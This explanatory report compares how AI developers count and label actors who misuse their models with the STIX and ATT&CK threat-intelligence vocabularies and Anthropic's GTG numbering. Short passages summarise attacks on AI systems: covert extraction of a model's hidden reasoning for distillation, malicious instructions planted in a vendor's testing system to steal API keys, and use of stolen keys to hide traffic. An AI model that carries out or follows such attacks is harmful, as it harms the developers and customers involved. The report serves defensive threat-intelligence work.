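# Classifying those who misuse AI models: threat group taxonomies and shared vocabularies

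## What do AI developers' threat reports record, and what would common terms add?

AI developers, the companies that train and serve AI models, regularly close the accounts of people who use those models to do harm, including government hackers, fraud rings, propagandists and sellers of spyware. Some developers publish their findings in threat reports. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began doing so in February 2024, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) presents the company as the first AI research lab to publish such reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued reports in March, August and November 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September 2026. Google also publishes a series. The November 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covers misuse of Google's Gemini models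 and of other companies' tools.

Each company names, sorts and counts the people it bans in its own way. Network defenders met a similar problem earlier and built shared standards for describing attackers, chiefly the STIX data format and ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Both standards were developed around break-ins to computer networks. AI developers see misuse mainly as text typed into a model, and whether the standards suit the people behind it depends first on what a developer can know about them.

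### What a developer can and cannot see

A developer's evidence starts with the user's account, which holds the prompts, the code and documents that the user pasted in, the model's replies and the technical traces of the connection. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) have four headings: actor, behaviour, completions (the model's outputs) and impact. The company knows a great deal about behaviour and completions, but has to investigate further to identify the actor and assess the impact.

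Users sometimes reveal who they are in their prompts. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a worker in a Cambodian romance-scam network asks ChatGPT for tax advice and gives "scammer" as an occupation. Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned had registered with foreign phone numbers and through VPNs, which hide a user's location, but then repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation with Claude. Connection data is weaker evidence, useful mostly in combination with other signs. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) concludes that a set of accounts probably came from China, based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, VPN use and a good deal of police terminology. Companies that sell access also hold payment records, though none of the cases described here relies on them.

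An account does not reliably identify one person. Anthropic reported that one operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false political news. In the same report, a politically motivated hacker spent a month using stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to access a model, so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners.

A single account can also be connected to a large operation. OpenAI banned one account, linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, whose user wanted help polishing status reports on "cyber special operations". Those reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. ChatGPT had refused to help the same user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but about two weeks later the user came back with a progress report on it. OpenAI's investigators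 then searched the open internet and found a few uses of the campaign's hashtag, with hardly any audience.

That search was necessary because developers see little of what happens after a reply leaves their service. OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking malware developer who had obtained individually harmless pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere, but the company could not verify any of that later activity. For the romance scam, OpenAI relied mainly on the scammers' own inputs, which suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not check these figures, and scammers may have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses.

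Judgements of impact are uncertain for the same reason. OpenAI first put a Russian influence operation known as Stop News in the third of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far such an operation has spread. It did so largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI revised its rating after the French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to those sites.

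AI developers have two advantages in observing misuse. They may see an operation before anyone else does, while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material, whereas a social media company usually sees it only once the posts are circulating. They can also see more of an operation as the use of AI agents grows, because an agent issues commands and acts on the results. Anthropic described a Russian espionage actor that had AI run commands on victims' systems, harvest passwords and move through their networks. In a case like that, the developer's records include part of the break-in, and the case is much more like those that network defenders built their standards to describe.

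Unlike an AI developer, a security firm that investigates a breach typically has the malware from the victim's machines, the phishing emails and the logs of the compromised network, but seldom any record of how the attacker prepared. One case involved both kinds of evidence. The security firm Trellix had described phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions and the malware that followed. OpenAI separately banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts used to draft phishing emails and debug code for stealing browser passwords, and found that its indicators overlapped with Trellix's. It found no sign that its models had produced the malware in Trellix's campaigns. The same people may have been behind both sets of activity, but the overlap did not prove it, and OpenAI declined to make its own attribution.

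### The basic terms

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) defines threat intelligence as collecting, analysing and sharing information about cyber threats so that organisations can anticipate, detect and respond to attacks.

In 2025 OpenAI banned a set of accounts whose Chinese-speaking users were writing phishing emails and improving malware. The accounts and their use form an *activity cluster*, meaning observed activity that analysts judge to belong together, whether or not they know who is behind it. The users are the *threat actor*, a person, group or organisation that analysts judge to be acting with harmful intent. The cluster overlapped with activity that two security firms were already following, Proofpoint as UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity as UTA0388. A cluster with a lasting name or number like these is a *threat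 group*. The evidence for the overlap included an *indicator* (a checkable trace), in this case an email address that had been used to register a ChatGPT account and, according to public reporting, to send phishing messages.

*Attribution* is the judgement of who is behind an activity, together with a level of confidence. Here OpenAI said only that the actors had the hallmarks of operations serving Chinese intelligence. Clustering is a separate step, and an analyst can take either step without the other. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* names one cluster of accounts "Data Center Bandwagon" but says only that the accounts probably originated in China. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says its team attributes activity "where the evidence allows".

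ATT&CK also distinguishes a *tactic*, which is an attacker's immediate aim, from a *technique*, which is a way of reaching it. For example, getting a first foothold in a network is a tactic, and phishing is one technique for it.

A *controlled vocabulary* is an agreed list of defined terms from which a person describing something must choose. Users of the Breakout Scale, for example, must choose from six categories. A *taxonomy* is a controlled vocabulary whose terms are arranged in classes and subclasses. In ATT&CK, for instance, the technique Develop Capabilities includes a narrower entry for developing malware.

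Applying any of these terms first requires distinguishing misuse of a model from attacks on it. Someone who has a model write phishing emails is misusing it, and the harm falls on the recipients. Attacks target the model itself, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to make it fail. Krawczyk and colleagues address attacks, as does most of ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue for AI systems, while developers' threat reports deal mainly with misuse.

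Some operations, though, both misuse AI and attack AI systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who extracted the model's protected internal reasoning, which others could use to train a rival model. They did this by manipulating ordinary interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or entering a database, so they were misusing an account and attacking the model at the same time. Anthropic's report describes another actor who planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's testing system, obtained the vendor's API keys from it, and used those keys to continue breaking into other targets. A vocabulary that allowed only one label per operation would leave out either the misuse or the attack.

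### Why the published counts do not add up

By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks. In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. These figures can't be compared to show which company has the bigger problem, or added to give a total number of bad actors, because they differ in almost every respect, including whether they count networks or accounts.

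| | OpenAI | Guru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | over 40 | 832 |
| Unit | networks | accounts |
| Period | February 2024 to October 2025 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Misuse covered | cyber operations, scams, covert influence and abuses by authoritarian governments | cyber operations only |
| Basis for inclusion | disrupted and publicly reported | banned, with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK |

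The difference in unit is the biggest obstacle to comparing the counts. Forty of OpenAI's networks would come to 800 accounts if they averaged 20 each, but only 120 if they averaged three. The case studies often give only "a cluster" or "a small set" where this calculation needs a number. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" for the same 832 items, so someone who rotated through 29 accounts, as the Bangladeshi operator did, could appear as 29 actors. The Chinese law enforcement account would count once, despite its hundreds of staff. The "Date Bait" romance scam has no obvious count, because OpenAI describes it as a cluster of accounts plus one API customer.

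OpenAI has also changed the unit it counts. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) counts "more than 20 operations and deceptive networks", and the June issue of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has ten "cases". These may be different words for the same kind of thing, but the wording alone is not enough to tell.

Even if every report used the same unit, a combined total could count the same actor twice. In 2025, for example, OpenAI learned from an Anthropic report that an influence operation on Claude was linked to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before under the name "A2Z". Guru and colleagues anonymised the accounts in their data, so outsiders cannot check it for similar duplicates. A rising count also does not necessarily mean that misuse is rising, because a company that improves its detection will ban more people even if the number of offenders stays the same.

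### Three uses for common terms

Common terms could help developers recognise the same actor on two platforms, track trends, and pass on cases in a form others can use. Each of these uses needs a different kind of term, though people tend to discuss them together as "information sharing".

To recognise an actor, investigators need names, a record of which names overlap, and the indicators that support the match. OpenAI's investigators made the A2Z match because Anthropic had published enough detail, quickly enough, for them to see the connection. Broad categories don't help with this, because different actors can belong to the same one. For example, Anthropic describes a French advertising agency and an Istanbul technology company that both sold covert influence to clients.

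A shared list also needs to record how strong each match is. OpenAI found an X account that had posted both a cartoon from the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts and images that an earlier Chinese operation had shared, but judged this too little evidence to link those accounts to that operation. A list that allowed only "same" or "different" would have recorded this case wrongly.

Names are nearly useless for counting trends, which depends on an agreed unit and a set of categories that different analysts would apply in the same way. The Breakout Scale comes closest at present, since OpenAI and Anthropic both use it for influence operations, but the Stop News revision shows that a shared scale does not improve the underlying evidence.

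No such scale exists for how much of the work the AI did, and the two companies' findings on this are hard to reconcile. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that actors were fitting AI into their existing ways of working and gaining no new offensive capability. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations it described. Attackers may well have changed between the two reports. But Claude and ChatGPT may also attract different users, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical. Readers can mostly only guess at which explanation is right, but they could begin to separate them if both companies applied common categories for the AI's role to all the cases they handle.

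Passing a case on requires an agreed structure for where each fact goes and how it relates to the others. Developers already share indicators with partners, and a list of web domains or IP addresses is easy to share because the recipient can block them without knowing much else. The rest of a case is harder to pass on. OpenAI's headings suit a human reader, but they change from report to report. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) was using "AI activity" and "non-AI activity" instead of the earlier "behaviour" and "completions".

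A record also needs more than one field for the actor. Anthropic traced a network of some 70 fake news sites to the French agency but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles, so the record needs one field for the operator and another for the client, with the second left empty. It also needs to show where each fact came from. The romance scammers' inputs suggested "hundreds of targets at a time", and if the format omits that source, the next company receives an unverified claim as a finding.

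## How do the established cyber threat standards describe an adversary?

Network defenders already have a format, STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), with separate fields for many of the facts that AI developers' case studies give in running text. It lets one organisation's computers pass threat intelligence to another's. OASIS, the international standards consortium that maintains STIX, started from specifications by the US Department of Homeland Security and approved version 2.1 on 10 June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (OASIS, 2025) reprints that standard with draft corrections, one of which adds a new type of actor.

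A STIX record consists of objects and the links between them. An object may represent a trace, such as a file or an IP address, or something that analysts infer, such as a campaign or the people behind it. ATT&CK is a catalogue of specific groups and what they have done. MITRE publishes ATT&CK's contents in STIX format, but the two offer very different information about what kind of adversary a group is.

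### The threat actor object

OASIS uses "threat actor" in its usual sense, which requires malicious intent. The object that represents a threat actor must have a name. All other descriptive fields are optional, and they cover the actor's types, roles, goals, sophistication, resource level, motivations and aliases, as well as a free-text description and the dates of the first and last sightings.

The standard includes an invented example, a gang named Evil Org, with the aliases Syndicate 1 and Evil Syndicate 99. Its type is "crime-syndicate" and its role is "director". Its goals are "Steal bank money" and "Steal credit cards". Its sophistication is "advanced", its resource level is "team" and its primary motivation is "organizational-gain".

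The goals and aliases are free text. The other values come from *open vocabularies*, which are lists of suggested values that users can add to. STIX also has closed lists, such as the one for encryption algorithms, that users cannot add to, but none of the fields specific to threat actors uses one. Two organisations can therefore both follow the standard and still use different words for the same kind of actor.

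### Thirteen types of actor

| Type | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| activist | Supporters of a social or political cause who try to disrupt an organisation or damage its image |
| competitor | A business rival looking for an advantage, usually by copying trade secrets or other data |
| crime-syndicate | A large, well-resourced criminal enterprise |
| criminal | An individual or a very small or informal group, often after money |
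| hacker | Someone who breaks into networks for the thrill or the challenge |
| insider-accidental | An employee, contractor or other trusted person who exposes the organisation to harm by mistake |
| insider-disgruntled | A current or former insider retaliating for a perceived wrong |
| nation-state | People who work for a government or at its direction |
| private-sector | Businesses that develop and sell attack tools and services |
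| sensationalist | Someone who exposes sensitive information to embarrass its owner, mainly for notoriety |
| spy | Someone who secretly collects sensitive information to use, pass on or sell |
| terrorist | Someone who uses extreme violence to advance a social or political agenda |
| unknown | Actors about whom there is too little information to choose a type |

Twelve of these values date from the 2021 standard. The draft list of corrections, OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025), adds "private-sector". OASIS (2025) took public comments on the draft until 7 May 2025. The new type covers hackers for hire and spyware sellers, who often let their customers choose the targets. It is unclear from the definition whether the type also covers sellers of covert influence, such as the French advertising agency and the Istanbul technology company in Anthropic's report.

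An actor can have several types at once, which is necessary because the types classify actors in different ways. "Nation-state" is about whom the actor works for, "spy" is about what the actor does, and the two insider types are about the actor's relationship to the victim. A government hacker who steals secrets is both "nation-state" and "spy". "Criminal" and "crime-syndicate" differ mostly in size. Allowing several types makes them hard to count, because totals by type can exceed the number of actors and depend on how often analysts add a second label.

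The accidental insider type also conflicts with the definition of a threat actor, which involves malicious intent, because OASIS describes these insiders as "non-hostile."

### Where the list came from

The list's history helps explain the oddity. Many of the types go back to the threat agent library that Tim Casey published at Intel in 2007, a set of about twenty standard characters for use in risk assessment. Casey described each one by attributes such as intent, access, skill and resources. A company assessing its own risks has good reason to include careless employees, since they can do as much damage as hostile ones. OASIS lists Casey as a member of the committee behind STIX, and the standard's text still has traces of his library. For example, its explanation of personal motives describes an analyst who joins a "Data Miner corporation", a term that matches one of Casey's characters.

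This origin matters for AI developers because several of the types define the actor by their relationship to the victim. A competitor competes with the victim, and an insider is someone the victim trusted. An AI developer is usually not the victim. If a disgruntled bank clerk used ChatGPT to plan the theft of customer records, the clerk would be an insider to the bank, but OpenAI could apply that label only if the prompts revealed where the clerk worked.

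The first generation of STIX had a different list, the STIX Project's *ThreatActorTypeVocab 1.0*. Eight of its 17 values are for kinds of "eCrime actor", including malware developers, money-laundering networks, spam services and "underground call services". Another four are for hackers, three of them specifically for white, grey and black hats (from well-meaning to criminal).

Version 2.1 has only two types for criminals, and some of the old detail has moved to the roles field, which includes "malware-author". Money laundering, spam and call services have no counterpart among the newer types or roles. The older list is in some ways more useful for a developer whose reports include romance scams and other fraud.

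The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for the event logs that security products generate, names only four types of threat actor: nation-state, cybercriminal, hacktivist and insider. It also includes "unknown" and "other". Analysts would probably agree more often when choosing from such a short list. But the list puts a lone thief and a crime syndicate in the same category, and companies that sell spyware would mostly fall under "other".

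### Roles, goals and motives

STIX suggests seven roles:

- An *agent* carries out attacks, for itself or at someone else's direction.
- A *director* decides what the operation does and aims for.
- An *independent* acts alone.
- An *infrastructure-architect* designs the environment for an attack.
- An *infrastructure-operator* runs the servers, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or other services that deliver it.
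- A *malware-author* writes malicious tools.
- A *sponsor* pays.

An actor can have more than one role, for example by both financing and directing attacks. Roles can also distinguish an operator from its client. Anthropic could record the French agency as one threat actor, with the role of agent, and an unidentified customer as another, with the role of sponsor. However, a role describes the actor as a whole rather than its part in a particular operation. If the agency also ran a campaign of its own, its record would list "agent" and "director" without showing which role applied to which campaign.

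OASIS distinguishes an actor's *goals* (what it is trying to do) from its *motivation* (why). In the standard's example, an actor is motivated by personal gain, and its goal is to steal credit card numbers. It may then run a campaign with the narrower objective of breaking into a large retailer's payment terminals.

OASIS suggests ten motivations: accidental, coercion, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organizational-gain, personal-gain, personal-satisfaction, revenge and unpredictable. An actor has one primary motivation and can have several secondary ones. A separate field records the personal motives of individuals, since someone may attack for an organisation's political ends but take part for the salary. The list has no "unknown" value, and OASIS reserves "unpredictable" for truly random and probably bizarre events, so an analyst who cannot tell the motive should leave the field empty.

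The standard's own example gives Evil Org's motive as "organizational-gain", which OASIS defines as seeking an advantage over a competing organisation, but Evil Org wants to steal money from banks. "Personal-gain" seems a better fit, because its definition mentions financial fraud and allows for people who band together for profit. If the example can reasonably be coded in two ways, analysts at different companies will sometimes disagree too, and their counts of motives will differ even when their cases are alike.

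### Skill and resources

The scale for sophistication has seven levels.

| Level | What the actor can do |
|---|---|
| none | Run tools without understanding them, with an average user's skills; cannot launch targeted attacks |
| minimal | Use well-known scripts against known weaknesses, while relying on others for tools and planning |
| intermediate | Use existing attack toolkits proficiently and plan an operation, with the skills of an IT professional |
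| advanced | Build tools of their own, but only for weaknesses that are already public |
| expert | Attack unknown weaknesses as well, and write malicious tools from scratch |
| innovator | Discover new weaknesses and invent new attacks, usually in a well-funded team |
| strategic | Plant weaknesses in commercial products during design, manufacture or supply, with the backing of a state |

A separate scale ranks an adversary's resources on six levels. An *individual* has only an average person's means. A *club* is a lasting group of volunteers, such as activists who swap tips on a blog. A *contest* is a short-lived gathering that ends once the participants reach a single goal. A *team* has a leader and a formal structure and usually works in one region. An *organization* is larger and typically works in several regions, and a *government* controls public assets.

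OASIS separates skill from resources because a brilliant attacker may have little money, and a novice may have the backing of a crime ring. The separation is incomplete, since the definitions of the top two skill levels also include references to funding or a state. Evil Org is again slightly awkward to classify, because its resource level is "team", although OASIS gives a crime syndicate as a typical "organization".

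Most steps up the skill scale depend on who makes the tools. Actors at the lower levels use tools made by other people, while those at "advanced" and above make their own. Someone who has a chatbot write new malware is hard to place on this scale, because they can produce original tools while understanding them no better than a "minimal" actor. OASIS describes the field as the skill an actor "must have to perform the attack". On that wording, the analyst should ask how much skill the attack requires of someone with a model's help, and the answer will change as models improve. The same rating may therefore mean different things in 2021 and 2026.

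### Actor, intrusion set, campaign and identity

STIX has separate objects for several things that people loosely call "the attacker". A *campaign* is a set of malicious activities against specific targets over a period of time, usually with a clear objective. OASIS gives the example of a crime syndicate attacking the executives of a fictional bank during the summer of 2016 to learn about a merger.

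An *intrusion set* can include many campaigns and last for years. It groups behaviour and resources that analysts believe a single organisation is directing. Analysts can add new activity to an intrusion set without knowing who is behind it, so it is the closest STIX equivalent to an activity cluster or a threat group. The threat actor is the people behind the activity, who may support several intrusion sets at once or move from one to another.

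An *identity* is an actual person or organisation, or a class of them, such as all hospitals. Identity objects can also represent victims and sources of information. In one of OASIS's examples, an actor with the handle jay-sm17h turns out to be John Smith. The threat actor object holds the handle, the identity object holds the real name, and a link labelled "attributed-to" connects them.

The same label can connect a campaign to an intrusion set, and an intrusion set to a threat actor. Each link can have its own level of confidence, so an analyst can be nearly certain that two campaigns belong together but much less sure who ran them. Other organisations can attach an opinion to a link, on a five-point scale from "strongly-disagree" to "strongly-agree". In OASIS's example, one analyst strongly disagrees with a colleague's link to PandaCat because PandaCat has spent three years attacking targets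 in Spain and the change in targets seems too great.

Analysts can use a separate link, "originates-from", to state that an intrusion set comes from a country. OASIS says they should not use this link for attribution, and a location object for the United States means the territory, not its government. The link suits a finding like OpenAI's on "Data Center Bandwagon", which gave only a probable country.

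Aliases are recorded less precisely, as a plain list of names with no field for each name's source or the strength of the match. The list's meaning also varies slightly between objects. A threat actor's aliases are other names it is believed to use, while an intrusion set's are any alternative names that identify it, including those that security companies invent. For a partial or doubtful match, an analyst can instead link two intrusion sets as "related-to" each other, with a confidence level and an explanation. OpenAI's comparison of the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts with an earlier Chinese operation would be a weak link of this kind.

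For AI developers, the most awkward feature of this design is that an intrusion set has fields for goals, motivation and resource level but not for type, role or sophistication, which only a threat actor object has. A developer that has found a cluster of accounts and suspects that they serve a government must therefore create a threat actor object for the unidentified people behind them before it can use the label "nation-state". This is technically easy, but a recipient may take the added object as a sign that the developer knows more about the actor than it does.

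The kinds of evidence STIX can hold also reflect its origins. It has 18 kinds of object for observed traces, including files, email messages, network traffic and Windows registry keys, but none for a prompt or a model's reply. Its suggested types for user accounts include Facebook, Twitter, Unix and Windows, but no AI service. Analysts can put prompts and replies in a general-purpose "artifact" object, which can hold any data, and can use account types that aren't on the list, but each company would probably do this differently.

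### Groups and campaigns in ATT&CK

The only adversaries in STIX are invented examples such as Evil Org. Analysts can find real ones in ATT&CK, where MITRE defines groups as "activity clusters that are tracked by a common name in the security community". MITRE uses "group" for anything originally reported as a threat group, an activity group or a threat actor, so ATT&CK, unlike STIX, does not distinguish the people from the activity. In the STIX version of its data, MITRE stores each group as an intrusion set.

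Each group has a permanent number beginning with G, which does not indicate the group's type or how many groups there are. A profile contains a short description, a list of associated groups, the techniques and software that public reports connect with the group, and links to campaigns. A campaign is intrusion activity over a limited period with common targets and objectives, and it has its own entry with a number beginning with C. MITRE links a campaign to a group if public reporting supports the connection. Otherwise, the campaign entry can stand alone.

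MITRE used to label its list of associated groups "Aliases". It now warns that the names do not overlap exactly and advises analysts to do further research. The Russian group APT29 has 14 associated names, including Cozy Bear and Midnight Blizzard, which come from several companies' naming schemes. Where a match is doubtful, MITRE often explains why in the description. For example, it notes that some analysts treat APT19 and Deep Panda as one group and that public information does not settle the question. These notes are more informative than an alias alone, but software cannot easily use them.

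Version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October 2026, contains 182 groups, 61 campaigns and 971 pieces of software, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Enterprise, the part that covers ordinary corporate networks, has 178 of the groups. The parts for mobile devices and industrial control systems have 20 and 14, and some groups appear in more than one part. The release also added techniques that involve AI.

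Because MITRE relies on public reporting, these figures don't measure how many groups exist. A group that only intelligence agencies know about will not appear, and a profile includes only published techniques. A long list of techniques may mean that the group is versatile, or that many companies have written about it.

### How MITRE describes a group's type

ATT&CK has no field for the type of actor, so where MITRE indicates a type, it does so in the description. MITRE describes Carbanak as a "cybercriminal group" and APT41 as a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group that also conducts operations for money. It describes Akira as both a "ransomware variant" (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and the entity that deploys it.

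Other descriptions are less detailed. The entry for Blue Mockingbird describes only a cluster of activity involving software that mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, with no indication of who runs it. Bouncing Golf has a group number, although it is described as a "cyberespionage campaign".

Free text can explain a classification in a way that a list of types can't. The group Cinnamon Tempest deploys ransomware, which would normally suggest a criminal, but MITRE explains that the group may really be after intellectual property or intelligence. MITRE bases this on the group's choice of victims, how briefly it uses each strain of ransomware, and its use of malware that analysts associate with government-sponsored groups. In STIX, an analyst could enter both "criminal" and "spy" as types, but would still have to explain why in the description.

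The disadvantage is that nobody can reliably sort or count the groups by type. MITRE describes some groups as "state-sponsored" and others as "China-based", "suspected Iranian" or "North Korea–aligned". Its introduction to the group pages does not define these phrases, so "China-based" could mean that a group works for the Chinese government or only that it works from China. Anyone counting the criminal groups among the 182 has to read each description and decide.

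### An example: Kimsuky

The profile of Kimsuky (G0094) shows how the parts fit together. Its opening description, which Glexia's *G0094* reproduces, calls Kimsuky a "cyber espionage group" based in North Korea and active since at least 2012. The group first targeted South Korean government agencies, think tanks and experts. Its later targets included the United Nations and organisations in the United States, Japan, Russia and Europe. It mainly sought information on foreign policy, nuclear policy and sanctions.

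MITRE created its profile of Kimsuky in August 2019 and last changed version 5.1 in November 2025, according to a copy of that version at Y-Security. The profile lists seven associated names: Black Banshee, Velvet Chollima, Emerald Sleet, THALLIUM, APT43, TA427 and Springtail. MITRE attributes the 2014 break-in at Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power to the group and names three other operations from 2018 and 2019. The profile also records that the group used commercial language models in 2023 to help with scripting, social engineering, reconnaissance and research into software weaknesses.

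The techniques are the most structured part of the profile. MITRE's machine-readable list for corporate networks, *Kimsuky (G0094)*, gives each technique's number, a sentence on how the group used it and the public report that supports that sentence. Under T1583, the technique of acquiring infrastructure, MITRE notes that Kimsuky paid for its infrastructure with stolen and laundered cryptocurrency, and cites a March 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. Under T1098.007, MITRE notes that the group used a Windows command to add accounts to user groups on a machine.

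MITRE's separate list for mobile devices, also titled *Kimsuky (G0094)*, belongs to the later version 5.2. It describes phishing emails with malicious QR codes, which lead victims from their work computers to their phones and help the attackers avoid checks on web links. Its sources include an FBI report from January 2026, so MITRE was still adding to the profile more than six years after creating it.

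Mandiant's report is about APT43, one of the seven associated names. MITRE does not treat such names as exact matches, yet the profile attributes a finding about APT43 to Kimsuky. This is reasonable if the two names cover nearly the same activity, but if they overlap only in part, the profile may combine the methods of different people. Readers can check the citation to see which name the original report used, but software that reads only the technique numbers would not detect the problem. The problem is especially likely with North Korean groups, because their operations overlap and some researchers put all of the country's state-sponsored hacking under the single name Lazarus Group.

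An analyst could turn part of the profile into a STIX threat actor quite easily. The types would be "nation-state" and "spy", the goals could come from the description, and the associated names could become aliases, though without MITRE's warning about them. The analyst would have to judge sophistication and resource level, because MITRE rates neither. A complete STIX record of Evil Org, however, would not be enough for an ATT&CK profile, because it doesn't include how the gang carries out its attacks.

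### STIX and ATT&CK compared

The main difference is that STIX offers a list of actor types, while ATT&CK profiles individual groups by their behaviour and mentions their type in free text, if at all. STIX can still hold a profile as detailed as any in ATT&CK, because a threat actor or intrusion set can link to techniques (which STIX calls attack patterns), malware and tools. ATT&CK has a strict controlled vocabulary for what attackers do, but not for who they are.

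| | STIX 2.1 | ATT&CK version 20 |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A format for exchanging records, with suggested vocabularies | A public catalogue of groups, campaigns, software and techniques |
| Who writes the entries | Any organisation that uses the format | MITRE |
| Real adversaries included | None | 182 groups and 61 campaigns |
| Objects for the adversary | Threat actor, intrusion set, campaign and identity | Group and campaign |
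| Type of actor | 12 suggested values, plus "private-sector" in the 2025 draft; an actor can have several | Free text, if at all |
| Role, skill, resources and motive | A field for each, with suggested values | Free text, if at all |
| Behaviour | Optional links to attack patterns, malware and tools | Numbered techniques, with a public source for each use |
| Other names | A plain list of aliases, or links with a confidence level | Associated groups, with a warning that matches are inexact |
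| Evidence | Public or private, as the producer chooses | Public reports only |

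## How do AI developers label the actors they report?

AI developers label actors in different ways, and they have not adopted STIX's actor types or ATT&CK's group numbers as their main labels. Anthropic numbers the actors it catches, and OpenAI gives most operations a nickname. Google and Microsoft, which tracked hackers long before they sold access to AI models, tend to connect AI use with groups they already follow. A label may therefore stand for a person, a company, a campaign or a cluster of activity, depending on who published it.

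### Anthropic's seven harm areas

Anthropic divides its September 2026 report into seven harm areas: cyber operations, scams and fraud, influence operations, surveillance, work on conventional weapons, misuse of biology, and distillation (the covert collection of a model's outputs to train a rival). The report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) presented cases individually, under headings such as "Vibe hacking" and "Remote worker fraud", except for four fraud cases that it grouped together.

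Each case appears under one harm area, even where it would suit two. One group sold cheap access to Claude, secretly served its customers a different model and stole their login details. Anthropic lists this case under cyber operations rather than scams and fraud. An Iranian actor who compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces is in the surveillance section rather than the weapons section. Totals by harm area would therefore depend partly on where the editors put such cases.

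Unlike the other areas, distillation mainly targets Anthropic itself, which is in much the same position as a company whose competitor is trying to copy its trade secrets.

The report has no fixed list of actor types. Its introduction mentions suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. The section on influence operations adds domestic political operators, firms that sell influence and an exiled opposition movement, and the section on surveillance adds state contractors. The distillation section refers to the Chinese AI companies it covers simply as "unauthorized labs".

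### What a GTG label covers

Anthropic gives most of its cases a GTG number. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, which the company defines as an internal designator for "actors observed to be abusing AI". In practice the labels cover very different things:

- GTG-50027 is one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who built a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service.
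- GTG-16005 is Alibaba, or at least the operators affiliated with it who ran a distillation campaign.
- GTG-34001 is three operations, each tied to a different Iranian propaganda institution.
- GTG-24015 is four accounts whose users prepared material for several Russian state media outlets.
- GTG-50014 is several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. The affiliates seem to have had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic judged that they belonged to the same overall operation.

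In STIX terms, the Malian consultant would be a threat actor. The ShinyHunters clusters would fit better as an intrusion set, or perhaps as several. The GTG label does not distinguish threat actors from intrusion sets, so a recipient has to read the case to learn whether the number refers to people or to activity that analysts have grouped.

Anthropic also assigns its own number when an actor already has a public name. For example, it calls one Russian espionage actor GTG-20006. It notes that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, which MITRE calls APT29.

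The five biological cases have no GTG numbers. Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. Leaving them unlabelled fits the usual definition of a threat actor, which requires malicious intent, but Anthropic does not give this as its reason.

Anthropic often states its confidence in specific claims as low, medium or high, but does not define these levels or apply them to whole cases. For GTG-14022, a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, the company has medium confidence that the actor was a contractor rather than a state body, and high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor. For many other judgements, it uses only a word such as "likely" or "suspected". It describes a Kenyan campaign, for example, as "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition.

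### Do the numbers encode origin and harm?

Anthropic does not explain how it numbers GTGs. The digits seem to follow a pattern, judging from the 39 labels that the September 2026 report gives to its own cases.

| Digit | Labels with it in first place | Labels with it in second place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1: a Russian-run influence operation in the Central African Republic | 10: all 6 cyber cases and 4 surveillance cases |
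| 1 | 16: all based in China | None |
| 2 | 4: Russian actors and people working for Russian state media | None |
| 3 | 5: all Iranian | None |
| 4 | None | 15: all 9 influence cases and 6 surveillance cases |
| 5 | 9: criminals, a hacktivist, and actors connected with France, Kenya, Bangladesh, Mali and elsewhere | 1: the only fraud case |
| 6 | None | 7: all the distillation cases |
| 7 | None | 6: all the weapons cases |
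| 8 | 4: actors connected with the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Yemen and the exiled Iranian opposition | None |

The first digit seems to indicate origin, at least for China, Russia and Iran, whether or not a state was involved. For example, a Chinese studio that ran deceptive dating apps is GTG-15001, and a freelance team in Russia that worked on drone software is GTG-27005. The digit does not simply follow language, since a Russian-speaking extortionist is GTG-50020.

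GTG-04001 is the clearest exception. Anthropic describes it as a Russian state-directed operation, so its first digit should be 2. Anthropic may have assigned the number before it knew who was responsible and then kept it, or 0 may have another meaning. The report doesn't contain enough information to tell.

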